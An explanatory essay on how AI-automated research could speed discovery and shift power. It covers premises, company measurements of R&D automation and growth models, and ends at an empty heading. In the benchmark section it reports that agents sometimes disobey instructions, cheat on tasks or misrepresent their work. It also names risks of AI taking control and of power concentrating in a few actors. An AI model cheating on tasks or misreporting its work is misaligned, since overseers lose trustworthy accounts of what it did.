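# Automated research and rapid shifts in power

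## The argument in outline

Automated research is research in which AI systems do work that human researchers would otherwise do, such as reading the literature, writing code, designing experiments and interpreting results. Several philosophers, economists and computer scientists argue that it could speed up discovery so much that the state, company or small group with the most access to these systems would gain a commanding position before anyone else could respond. Some critics doubt that discovery would speed up much. Others expect it to, but think that rivals would copy the advances or that existing institutions would hold the leader in check.

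Research affects power because it leads to new weapons, cheaper production and better organisation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives examples of each. The destructive power of the world's explosives rose ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s, because physicists invented nuclear weapons and states mass-produced them. In production, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an industrial explosion, meaning rapid growth of physical output once AI and robots can build more factories and robots with little human labour. A state that reinvested more of its output could then outgrow the rest. AI could also change how rulers organise power. A dictator today needs soldiers and officials, who can desert him, but he would not need them if obedient AI systems did their jobs. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November 2026 that coming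 models could dramatically accelerate research in biology, weapons and economics, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

### Terms

Power is the ability to get one's way against opposition. It is relative, so if every army became ten times stronger, no army would gain power over another. An actor is a state, a company, a branch of government or a small group that can act together. One actor can be part of another, as a board is part of a company or a presidency is part of a state, so power can shift within a country while the balance between countries stays the same.

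Access is an actor's practical ability to use AI systems for its own purposes. It depends on how good the systems are, how many copies the actor can run, what restrictions apply and how early the actor gets them. A paying customer has some access. The staff of a frontier developer (a company that builds some of the most capable AI systems) may have much more because of internal deployment. This is the developer's use of a system inside the company, often before or without a public release.

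Five technical terms recur. Compute is the hardware used to train and run AI systems, and the calculations that hardware performs. Training produces a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Running a model, which engineers call inference, means using it once it has been trained. Each extra copy needs more compute but no new training. Tokens are the short pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that a language model reads and writes. An open-weight model has weights that its developer publishes, so anyone with enough hardware can run it without asking permission.

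Two units let us compare AI with people. Research effort is the total thinking work going into research, measured as the number of human researchers who would contribute the same amount. An AI researcher is the amount of running AI that does the work of one human researcher. It is a unit of measurement rather than a single program, so one program running in many copies may count as thousands of AI researchers. To estimate how many AI researchers a company could run, an analyst can divide the tokens its hardware can generate in a day by the tokens a model uses to do one day of a researcher's work.

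### Origin of the idea

The statistician I. J. Good (1966) described an "ultraintelligent machine", one that outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual task. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those tasks, such a machine could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky opens *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with Good's passage and notes that many writers have since questioned the argument. He treats it as a problem about growth rates, asking how much more thinking ability an agent gains by reinvesting what it already has. Good was concerned with the gap between machines and humans, and did not ask what would happen between the people who owned such a machine and everyone else.

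In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether the leading AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, his term for an advantage large enough to let one actor achieve complete world domination. An online reading group discussed the chapter that autumn in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), where the AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that the answer depended on speed and surprise. If the capacity to do AI research quickly went from a small part of the world's resources to most of them, and few people saw this coming, a company with 0.01 percent of those resources could end up with 90 percent. Without rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He thought the abrupt case was not very likely, and that clear communication could make it even less likely.

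Twelve years later Christiano, by then a member of OpenAI's board and speaking in a personal capacity, said there was a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports the remark and adds that this timeline is unusually short even among people who worry about extreme risks, most of whom think in terms of a few years.

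Between those two dates the argument had widened from AI to research in general. In March 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse argued that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. To convey the pace, they imagined the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into the ten years after 1925, with about 200 days between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first test of an atomic bomb. They listed concentration of power among the challenges such a decade would bring, along with new weapons, the risk that AI systems take control, and the moral status of digital minds.

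*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) gave concentration of power a more prominent place. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and people who work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They name three main risks: AI capabilities could outgrow society's capacity to adapt, humans could lose control of AI systems, and checks on power could erode. They argue that existing checks, whether between states or between branches of one government, work "only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others". They call all of these effects uncertain and list ways the checks might survive.

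### The intelligence explosion and the technology explosion

In this literature, "explosion" can refer to two different events, which makes them easy to confuse. An intelligence explosion is an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. A technology explosion is a large, sustained rise in the rate of technical progress across many fields, such as medicine, materials, power generation and weapons.

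A technology explosion could occur without an intelligence explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a conservative scenario in which AI reaches parity, the point at which it contributes as much research effort as all human researchers together, just when a shortage of electricity stops training runs from growing. They also assume that AI does not set off a self-sustaining loop of improvements to its own software. AI research effort would still grow about fivefold a year as hardware was added and efficiency improved. Under their model of how research effort produces progress, that is more than enough for a century of advances in a decade.

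Conversely, Chan and colleagues accept that even AI systems superior to humans in general might not speed up technology much, because experiments take time, specialised materials need supply chains and regulators require compliance. An actor could then have far better AI than anyone else while its factories and laboratories improved at roughly the old pace. Its advantage would come from what AI can do through a computer, such as cyberattacks or persuasion.

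Each route raises a different worry about power. A technology explosion that took years to build up would give rivals and legislatures some time to notice and adapt, although the changes would be enormous. An intelligence explosion might leave them only months, and it would begin inside a few companies.

The related phrase "recursive self-improvement" adds to the confusion because AI companies define it in different ways. *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, a September 2026 Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, found that some companies apply it to any contribution AI makes to improving models, while others reserve it for AI that improves models with full autonomy. The computer scientist John Thickstun points out in the report that recursive self-improvement in the broader sense has gone on for years, because programmers already use one generation of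 models to help write the code for the next. But for an intelligence explosion, AI's contribution has to be large enough to change the pace of AI progress dramatically.

### Five premises

The path from automated research to a shift in power has five steps.

1. AI can do most research work.
2. AI research effort can grow far faster than the human research workforce.
3. More research effort brings much faster technical progress.
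4. Access to AI researchers is uneven, and acceleration widens an early lead.
5. A technical lead turns into power before others can respond.

The full conclusion needs all five premises, so it is less likely to hold than any single one. If a reader gives each premise a probability of 80 percent, assuming the earlier ones hold, the probability that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. At 95 percent each it is 77 percent, and at 50 percent each it is 3 percent. The assumption that earlier premises hold matters because it can change how likely a later one seems. Someone who doubts the fifth premise at today's speed of progress might well accept it if the third had come true, because faster progress leaves others less time to react.

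If the first premise fails, AI remains an assistant. Humans still choose the questions and judge the results, and research can go only as fast as they do. AI research itself is now in roughly this situation. METR, a nonprofit research group, spent 11 weeks investigating at Anthropic, the frontier developer that makes the Claude models, and published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for the company's models had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, and much of it to human researchers who use AI as an assistant. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder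 Sam McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI published richer data the same month and found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar measure. The first premise may hold in some fields well before others. Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be an early case because it is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success.

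The second premise would fail if AI systems good enough to do research cost far more to run than today's, or if the supply of compute stopped growing. Sceptics in the Mother Jones article stress that recent gains came with huge infusions of money and computing power, which may not continue. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that total research effort would still grow far faster than before if AI progress slowed by a factor of one hundred. At recent rates, AI research effort would grow about 25-fold a year, compared with roughly 4 percent for human researchers. But that growth adds little to total research effort until AI's contribution is close to that of human researchers.

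The main threat to the third premise is that research needs scarce inputs other than thinking. More thinking does not make drug trials run faster, and a laboratory with a thousand times more ideas and the same equipment cannot test them all. So the premise may well hold only in part, with fast progress in mathematics and computer science and slower progress in particle physics and medicine. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that the slowest field does not set the overall pace, and that a century of progress in a decade requires only that enough fields move fast. Their reply works for progress as a whole, but the effect on power also depends on which fields those are. A state gains little over its rivals from new theorems unless they lead to something it can use, such as better weapons or a way to break ciphers.

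The fourth premise combines two claims, that access is uneven and that acceleration widens the lead, and either could be true without the other. Access is already uneven in one respect. The Indian Express notes that the models behind the acceleration at Anthropic are unreleased and used only by the company. The lead can be measured as a time lag, which is how many months the follower is behind, or as a capability gap, which is how much more the leader can do at a given moment. If progress speeds up, a constant lag of six months corresponds to a growing capability gap. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, the research institute GovAI's summary of the paper by Chan and colleagues, therefore warns that modest leads in capability could become decisive. Diffusion, the spread of a capability from the actor who had it first to others by publication, sale, imitation or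 theft, works in the other direction. If it is quick enough, everyone speeds up together and nobody gains much power over anyone else.

The last premise concerns people and institutions more than technology. In Katja Grace's reading group, Christiano thought an economically dominant firm was considerably more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to begin stealing the world's resources without serious repercussions. This objection assumes that those able to use force would notice in time and agree on what to do, and rapid technological change could make both harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare tenfold acceleration to a century of ordinary technological change in which every human being is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Legislatures and courts would keep their usual schedules while the technology they oversee advanced ten times faster. The premise could also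 hold in a limited form. An actor might come to dominate only cyber operations, or a few executives might escape their board's control while the state kept its hold on the company.

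## How much of research AI can do

People use "automating research" to mean anything from an AI system suggesting a line of code to one running a research programme on its own. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by the Georgetown University research centre CSET based on an expert workshop it hosted in July 2025, defines automation of AI research as any use of AI that accelerates it. That definition is too broad to resolve much of the disagreement about automation. CSET notes that some observers see the AI already used in research as evidence that full automation is coming, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. A scale with four levels makes it easier to tell what AI has done so far.

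1. Assistance: a researcher does the work and uses AI for parts of it, such as finding papers or suggesting code.
2. Defined tasks: a researcher specifies a task and what would count as success, and AI completes it.
3. Supervised projects: a researcher hands over a question. AI picks the methods, judges the results and changes course when an approach fails, while the researcher watches and can step in.
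4. Choosing what to study: AI decides which questions deserve the time and equipment.

The levels differ in how much a person still has to decide. A task can be extremely hard and still be well defined, as when a mathematician asks for a proof of a stated theorem. The argument's first premise, that AI can do most research work, requires AI to lead projects. Otherwise, research still has to wait for people to define each task and check each result.

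### Assistance and defined tasks

AI assists with nearly all work on research and code at the leading AI companies. Chan and colleagues quote Google as saying that almost all its work on code, technical design and research ideas involves AI to some degree. They also report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. That figure does not show how much of the work was automated, because an engineer could have dictated each function or asked for a whole feature and accepted the result.

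Benchmarks, which are standard tests with a fixed way of scoring, give better evidence about defined tasks. In one of them, CORE-Bench, a model is given the code and data behind a published paper and must rerun everything and confirm the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and nearly all of the time fifteen months later. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by the time a skilled person would need for them. It put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what METR's current tasks can measure.

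Agents, AI systems that work through a task in many steps by running programs and reading the results, have also beaten people in some contests. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Agents from the company Prime Intellect searched for faster ways to train a small language model and beat the human baseline. Wen and colleagues had several agents work in parallel on the AI safety problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. They reported that the agents got better results than people in a limited comparison.

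In both contests a computer could score each attempt, so the agents could try many variations and keep whatever raised the score. But a computer can't score much of AI research this way, such as picking the right hypotheses, knowing what evidence would settle a question, or noticing that an approach has failed and it is time to start over.

Automatic scoring has also helped outside AI research. In a system called AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes programs and an automatic test evaluates them. The system's developers report improvements on mathematical and computing tasks. In computer security, HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that an Anthropic project built on Mythos Preview has found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in major operating systems and other software.

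Scores in the sciences are lower but rising. R&D World gives Anthropic's own figures for Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, which tests agents on scientific research tasks. Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, scored 52.6 percent, up from 24.7 percent for its predecessor, Fable 5. The standard error is at most 4.5 points per model, so the difference is more than four times what chance variation would typically produce. But the test covers only work at a computer, and physical experiments separately limit how fast a science can advance.

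Success on a benchmark does not guarantee useful work. Chan and colleagues note that agents sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks, taken from the company's own research, that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

### OpenAI's "research intern"

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements.

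OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at tasks its researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026 at several levels of difficulty. But among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half involved at least one human intervention. Agents therefore completed fewer than half of all attempted tasks of that length without help. The analysis left out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine. Open-ended work is especially hard to judge, so leaving these tasks out may make the agents look more successful than they were.

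OpenAI also reported that by mid-August its median researcher was spending more than $600 a day on agents, at the prices outside customers pay. Agents in the research organisation were running for a total of 3.1 hours for every hour that people worked. Until June, they had run for fewer hours than people worked.

Agents at OpenAI put in three times as many hours of research as the people there, but nothing in the data shows that an hour of an agent's time is worth an hour of a researcher's. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* says the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they can replace. An agent may spend an afternoon on a task that a person would have finished in ten minutes, or that no one would have bothered to do.

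OpenAI also has evidence that is harder to dismiss as mere activity. Several teams held office hours to help colleagues with failing experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding sessions. Posts in one of the main internal help channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took up the questions. This suggests that agents are replacing some of the help colleagues used to give, though troubleshooting is a narrow part of research.

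### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic published a different measure, the R&D Automation Index, on 17 September. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the top three levels. At AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5 it would identify a problem, decide what to do, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement.

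Anthropic found that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

The index rates tasks, so "leads" does not mean the same thing as the supervised projects of the four-level scale. If Claude builds a dataset from a short instruction while an engineer monitors it, Claude can count as leading that task even though the engineer designed the project and will interpret the outcome. The 26 percent may therefore consist largely of defined tasks, done with less direction than before. Readers cannot tell from the figure alone how much of it involves whole projects.

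The method adds further uncertainty because it relies on Claude to assess AI's contribution. According to a Chinese-language report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages. It grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level. If Claude tends to overrate AI's contribution, both steps may share the error.

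The measured growth also depends on where the boundary between the levels lies. If a large group of tasks needed slightly less direction in August than in February, and that moved them from AL3 to AL4, the share that Claude leads would jump even though each task had changed only a little. The rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent is strong evidence that human direction is declining, but it does not mean that Claude became 26 times as useful.

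In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its models posed very little catastrophic risk through automated research. METR examined the argument with access to some unpublished material, and its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. The review predates the index and is not direct evidence about the 26 percent figure, but it is a reason to want outside checks on a company's account of its own automation.

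### Leading a project

Kirgis and colleagues tested how agents handle a whole research question, using two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. One investigated the personas that language models can take on and how to control them. The other sought a way to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike its training data. The agents had no access to the papers or their findings.

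Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model usage, extra funds for experiments, its own virtual computer and full web access. The original authors wrote the research question without hinting at promising approaches. They graded the finished results as they would a conference submission, from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

The papers scored 2 and 1. One reviewer called the choice of experiments and methods "bizarre". The other objected that the agent had tested a few signals, found that none worked, and then concluded that no useful signal of that kind existed.

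The engineering went much better. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing setups and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in to fix a bug in the software that connected the model to its tools, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The agents' success surprised the team, since nine of eleven collaborators surveyed before the experiment had expected them to get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

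The agents misjudged what to do with their results. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own, but they dropped the most ambitious ones after small, unconvincing tests. The agent working on personas had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, although they needed to redesign the study.

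Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Newer models might do better, and the team plans to test some. The result also doesn't show how much frontier AI development depends on questions like these. If most of it is raising well-defined scores, agents could speed it up considerably and still fail this test.

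An automated system that Lu and colleagues described in *Nature* in March 2026 had more success. According to Chan and colleagues, it generated its own research ideas, tested them and wrote up the results, and one of its papers passed peer review at a workshop of a top machine-learning conference. Kirgis and colleagues describe a trial that fits this description, in which an AI system from Sakana produced three manuscripts for a workshop in 2025. Reviewers who did not know who had written the manuscripts scored one above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it as agreed beforehand.

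One acceptance is weak evidence of quality because peer review is noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The workshop trial shows that AI can sometimes take a small study from idea to manuscript. The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues is a better guide to whether researchers could give AI a substantial question and rely on its answer, and in mid-2026 they could not.

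### Choosing what to study

Humans gave the agents their questions in that experiment, so it did not test whether AI can choose a worthwhile question. Anthropic calls this ability "research taste". HotHardware reports that Claude can carry out a well-specified experiment at superhuman speed but is still much worse than people at choosing goals. OpenAI says that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system.

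OpenAI also counted the tokens its agents produce in each phase of research, and high-level planning made up a minimal share. Token counts could understate the role of planning, since choosing an experiment takes far fewer words than coding it. But together with the company's statement about priorities, the counts indicate that researchers delegate a great deal of execution while mostly setting the agenda themselves.

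AI does better at some parts of choosing what to research. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems, in some situations, predicted more accurately than human experts which research ideas would succeed and which next steps were worth taking. These are again defined tasks, where the options are given and the predictions can be checked against outcomes. Proposing the options and noticing when none of them is good may be harder to learn because feedback is slower and less clear. Still, a system that ranked ideas reliably could take over much of a research manager's work, even if it proposed no ideas itself.

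Who chooses the research agenda matters for power as well as for the speed of research. According to The Decoder, Anthropic describes one possible future in which a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000 while humans keep control of its direction. This could happen without AI choosing its own research agenda, and it would put a very large research effort under the control of the few people who do choose.

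### Why a share of the work is not a speed-up

If Claude leads 26 percent of the work, it does not follow that work goes 26 percent faster, or four times as fast. Suppose AI takes over a share *p* of the time a project used to need and does that part *k* times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. The project then goes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

times as fast. Engineers know this as Amdahl's law. Its main consequence is that the part nobody has accelerated soon accounts for most of the remaining time.

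| Share of former working time | Time AI's part now takes | Overall speed |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | none | 1.35 times |
| 26% | a quarter of the former time | 1.24 times |
| 50% | none | 2 times |
| 80% | none | 5 times |
| 80% | a quarter of the former time | 2.5 times |

Even if AI did its 26 percent of tasks instantly, work would go only 1.35 times as fast. The lower speeds in the table also allow for time spent on supervision. The share of tasks may also differ from the share of time. If the 26 percent are mostly quick jobs that used to take a tenth of the working day, work would go only 1.11 times as fast.

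Other effects push the estimate up. The formula assumes that work outside the 26 percent goes at the old speed, but Claude also collaborates on most of that work. Suppose, for illustration, that it makes another 64 percent of the work go 1.5 times as fast and doesn't speed up the last 10 percent. Research overall would then go about 1.9 times as fast. Agents may also run useful experiments that nobody had time for, which would improve research without shortening any existing task. The 26 percent figure is therefore compatible with either a small or a large gain.

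The share of code that AI writes is also a poor guide to how much it speeds up research. Writing code is only one part of research, so having AI do 80 percent of it cannot by itself make research five times as fast. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, guessed in 2025 that engineers would become less than twice as productive even with AI writing 90 percent of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. Delays can also move to other steps. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the code. Anthropic responded by having Claude review every proposed change, so this bottleneck may ease too.

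Faster work by researchers speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor, because progress also depends on compute. How much smaller is disputed. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress would require a productivity gain roughly ten times the one it had observed. If the observed gain was fourfold, as supposed in the title of Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, researchers would need to work about 40 times as fast. Redwood disagreed and guessed that about five times as fast would be enough.

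One way to compare these estimates is to assume that the pace of progress rises as a fixed power of the speed at which researchers work. Anthropic's estimate, that progress doubles when researchers work 40 times as fast, then implies an exponent of about 0.19. Redwood's, that it doubles when they work five times as fast, implies about 0.43. If researchers truly worked four times as fast, progress would be about 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's estimate and 1.8 times as fast on Redwood's.

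METR's November 2026 investigation at Anthropic avoided this problem by looking at results, and found that the company's models were improving roughly twice as fast as before. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI risk researcher, had predicted an AI speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic's own estimate, in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 about six weeks earlier, was at least 1.5 times.

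METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, according to a news report on NewsBreak. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, which leaves room for other causes. If the company's pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounted for just over half of that rise, AI alone made progress about 1.45 times as fast. A doubling of the company's pace therefore does not establish that AI alone doubled it. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but thinks it is hard to say exactly how much.

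METR also warned that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade. AI already does best at these tasks, and developers can most easily train it to improve on them. Progress on messier work may have accelerated less, and METR's benchmark data would not show this difference.

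## Counting researchers, human and artificial

The argument's second premise is that AI research effort can grow far faster than the human research workforce. To test this premise, we need to know how fast each grows and how much AI contributes at the start.

### The human baseline

The usual figure for growth in human research effort comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which estimates that US research effort grew by an average of 4.3 percent a year between 1930 and 2015. The paper divides spending on research and development by the wage of a highly educated worker. This gives the number of such workers the money could have hired, rather than a headcount of researchers. If a country spends $300 billion on research when such a worker earns $100,000 a year, its research effort is 3 million researchers.

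Dividing spending by wages stops a pay rise from looking like extra researchers. But the measure still counts spending on laboratories and equipment as if it had hired people, so it mixes labour with physical capital, as Chan and colleagues point out. This makes the comparison with AI inexact, because adding an AI researcher does not add a laboratory.

At 4.3 percent a year, research effort doubles about every 16 years and grows 8.2-fold in fifty years. Chan and colleagues cite the same study for a hundredfold increase in the number of US researchers over seven decades, which is 6.8 percent a year. The discrepancy matters little here because both rates are far lower than those for AI. Growth in the number of human researchers may also slow. MacAskill and Moorhouse use 4 percent for simplicity and note that population growth, now around 1 percent a year and declining, ultimately limits the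 supply of researchers.

### How fast AI researchers could multiply

MacAskill and Moorhouse multiply two trends to get their figure for AI, growth of about 25 times a year. One is the falling cost of running a model of a given ability. When OpenAI released GPT-3.5 in late 2022, it charged $20 per million tokens. By early 2025, a model that scored better on a broad knowledge test cost about $0.04 per million. The price fell 500-fold in less than three years, or roughly tenfold a year.

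The other trend is growth in the hardware available for running models, which they put at very roughly 2.5-fold a year. Their main evidence is that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips in use had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. If each chip can run ten times as many copies of a model and there is 2.5 times as much hardware, the number of copies grows 25-fold.

This calculation assumes that developers use all their progress to run more copies of a model as good as last year's, and that research keeps a constant share of the hardware. In practice, developers use much of their progress to build better models. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore think 25 is probably too low, since developers would choose better models when those were worth more than extra copies. Their figure also leaves out improvements made after the main training run, such as better use of tools. Anthropic informally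 estimated that these add another threefold gain a year, which would raise the figure to 75.

In the conservative scenario, power shortages stop training runs from growing. Each year, efficiency improves 2.5-fold and the hardware for running models doubles, so the number of AI researchers grows fivefold.

If AI research effort multiplies by *g* each year, it takes ln 8.2 / ln *g* years to rise 8.2-fold, as much as human research effort grew in fifty years.

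| Growth per year | What it assumes | Time for an 8.2-fold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.043 times | Human research effort, 1930–2015 | 50 years |
| 2.5 times | More hardware, no gain in efficiency | 2.3 years |
| 5 times | Conservative scenario | 16 months |
| 25 times | Recent trends in cost and hardware | 8 months |

Cutting the yearly growth from 25-fold to fivefold only doubles the time, so the comparison holds even if the estimated growth rate is far off. Without any further gains in how efficiently models run, new hardware would still produce in a little over two years the growth that took the human workforce fifty.

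### Cheaper tokens and cheaper tasks

The figure of a tenfold yearly fall in running costs is based on token prices, which can be misleading because models differ in how many tokens they use for the same task. A model that reasons at length before answering may use many times as many tokens as one that answers immediately. If the price per token falls tenfold but a task takes four times as many tokens, the task becomes only 2.5 times cheaper.

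The result also depends heavily on which level of ability an analyst tracks. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that, across six benchmarks, the token price of reaching a given score had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year. For GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions, the price fell by a factor of 40 per year. The steepest declines came in the last year of the data, so they may not persist.

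Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, studied the cost of running a whole benchmark, which is closer to the price of a completed task. For a given level of performance, that cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. They also found that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks required costlier models. New abilities can therefore be expensive at first, even though their cost then falls quickly. The first AI system able to lead a research project might run in only a modest number of copies for a year or so before it became cheap enough to run millions.

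Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives a newer, higher estimate. It reports that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The trend behind the 25-fold figure has therefore continued, at least on tests of this kind. It is less clear whether the cost of a finished research project is falling as fast, because that cost also includes false starts and experiments.

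Multiplying 10 by 2.5 also counts some of the improvement in chips twice, because better chips are part of the growth in hardware and part of the reason models get cheaper to run. Data in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* allow a rough correction. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and each dollar spent on them buys 1.49 times as much computing power as the year before. Spending on chips has therefore grown about 2.5 / 1.49 ≈ 1.7-fold a year. Multiplying the fall in cost by 1.7 instead of 2.5 gives the growth in AI researchers without the double counting.

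- If costs fall 13-fold a year, as in Epoch AI's newer estimate, the number of AI researchers grows about 22-fold.
- If they fall 5- to 10-fold, as Gundlach and colleagues found, it grows about 8- to 17-fold.

On these figures, AI would match fifty years of human growth in 8 to 12 months.

A technical argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also points to the low end of this range. MacAskill and Moorhouse support their tenfold figure with a rule of thumb that doubling the effective compute used in training roughly halves the compute needed to run a model of fixed ability. But one of their two calculations for this rule implies that halving the compute needed to run the model takes four times the effective training compute. If so, a tenfold increase in effective training compute reduces the compute needed to run a model by a factor of only about 3.2. Together with 2.5 times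 as much hardware, that gives growth of about 8-fold a year.

Hardware may be improving faster than one would estimate from chip sales. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Agents work through long records of what they have read and done, so their speed depends on a chip's memory as well as its calculating speed. If capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year, hardware alone would deliver the 8.2-fold rise in about 17 months instead of 2.3 years.

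Research could also take a larger share of the hardware. The same collection includes an estimate that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents has recently doubled about every month. A developer can't keep that up indefinitely, because it will run out of capacity to move into research. Customers also want that capacity. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to generate them, for a model of fixed size, is growing only 3.4-fold. The demand figures are highly uncertain, but if they are roughly right, each AI researcher will occupy hardware that someone else would pay well to use.

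### Why the effect arrives late and then suddenly

AI's growth adds little to total research effort at first because AI starts from a small base. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a starting point of 100,000 AI researchers and roughly ten million human ones, so AI's contribution is 1 percent of the human total. Suppose that AI research effort then grows 25-fold a year and human effort 4 percent, with initial human effort set to 100.

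| Year | Human effort | AI effort | Combined effort | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | 1.05 times |
| 1 | 104 | 25 | 129 | 1.28 times |
| 2 | 108 | 625 | 733 | 5.7 times |
| 3 | 112 | 15,625 | 15,737 | 21 times |

In the year before the table starts, AI research effort also grew 25-fold, from 0.04 to 1, but combined effort grew only 5 percent, and few people would have noticed the difference from the usual 4 percent. Combined effort then grows 28 percent in the next year and more than fivefold in the year after that, while AI effort keeps growing 25-fold a year. AI effort matches human effort about 17 months after year 0, and from then on the total grows almost as fast as AI effort does.

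Slow growth in total research effort is weak evidence against the second premise, because the total would look much the same whether or not a surge was a year or two away. AI's contribution to that total is more informative but much harder to measure.

Slower growth would give more warning. If AI research effort grew fivefold a year, it would take nearly three years to go from 1 percent to parity. Growth could also run into limits before year 3. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that training runs can grow roughly another 10,000-fold before shortages of electricity and other inputs stop that growth, probably within a decade. If AI were still far below 1 percent when that happened, most of the surge would have to come from better software.

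### How many AI researchers could run today

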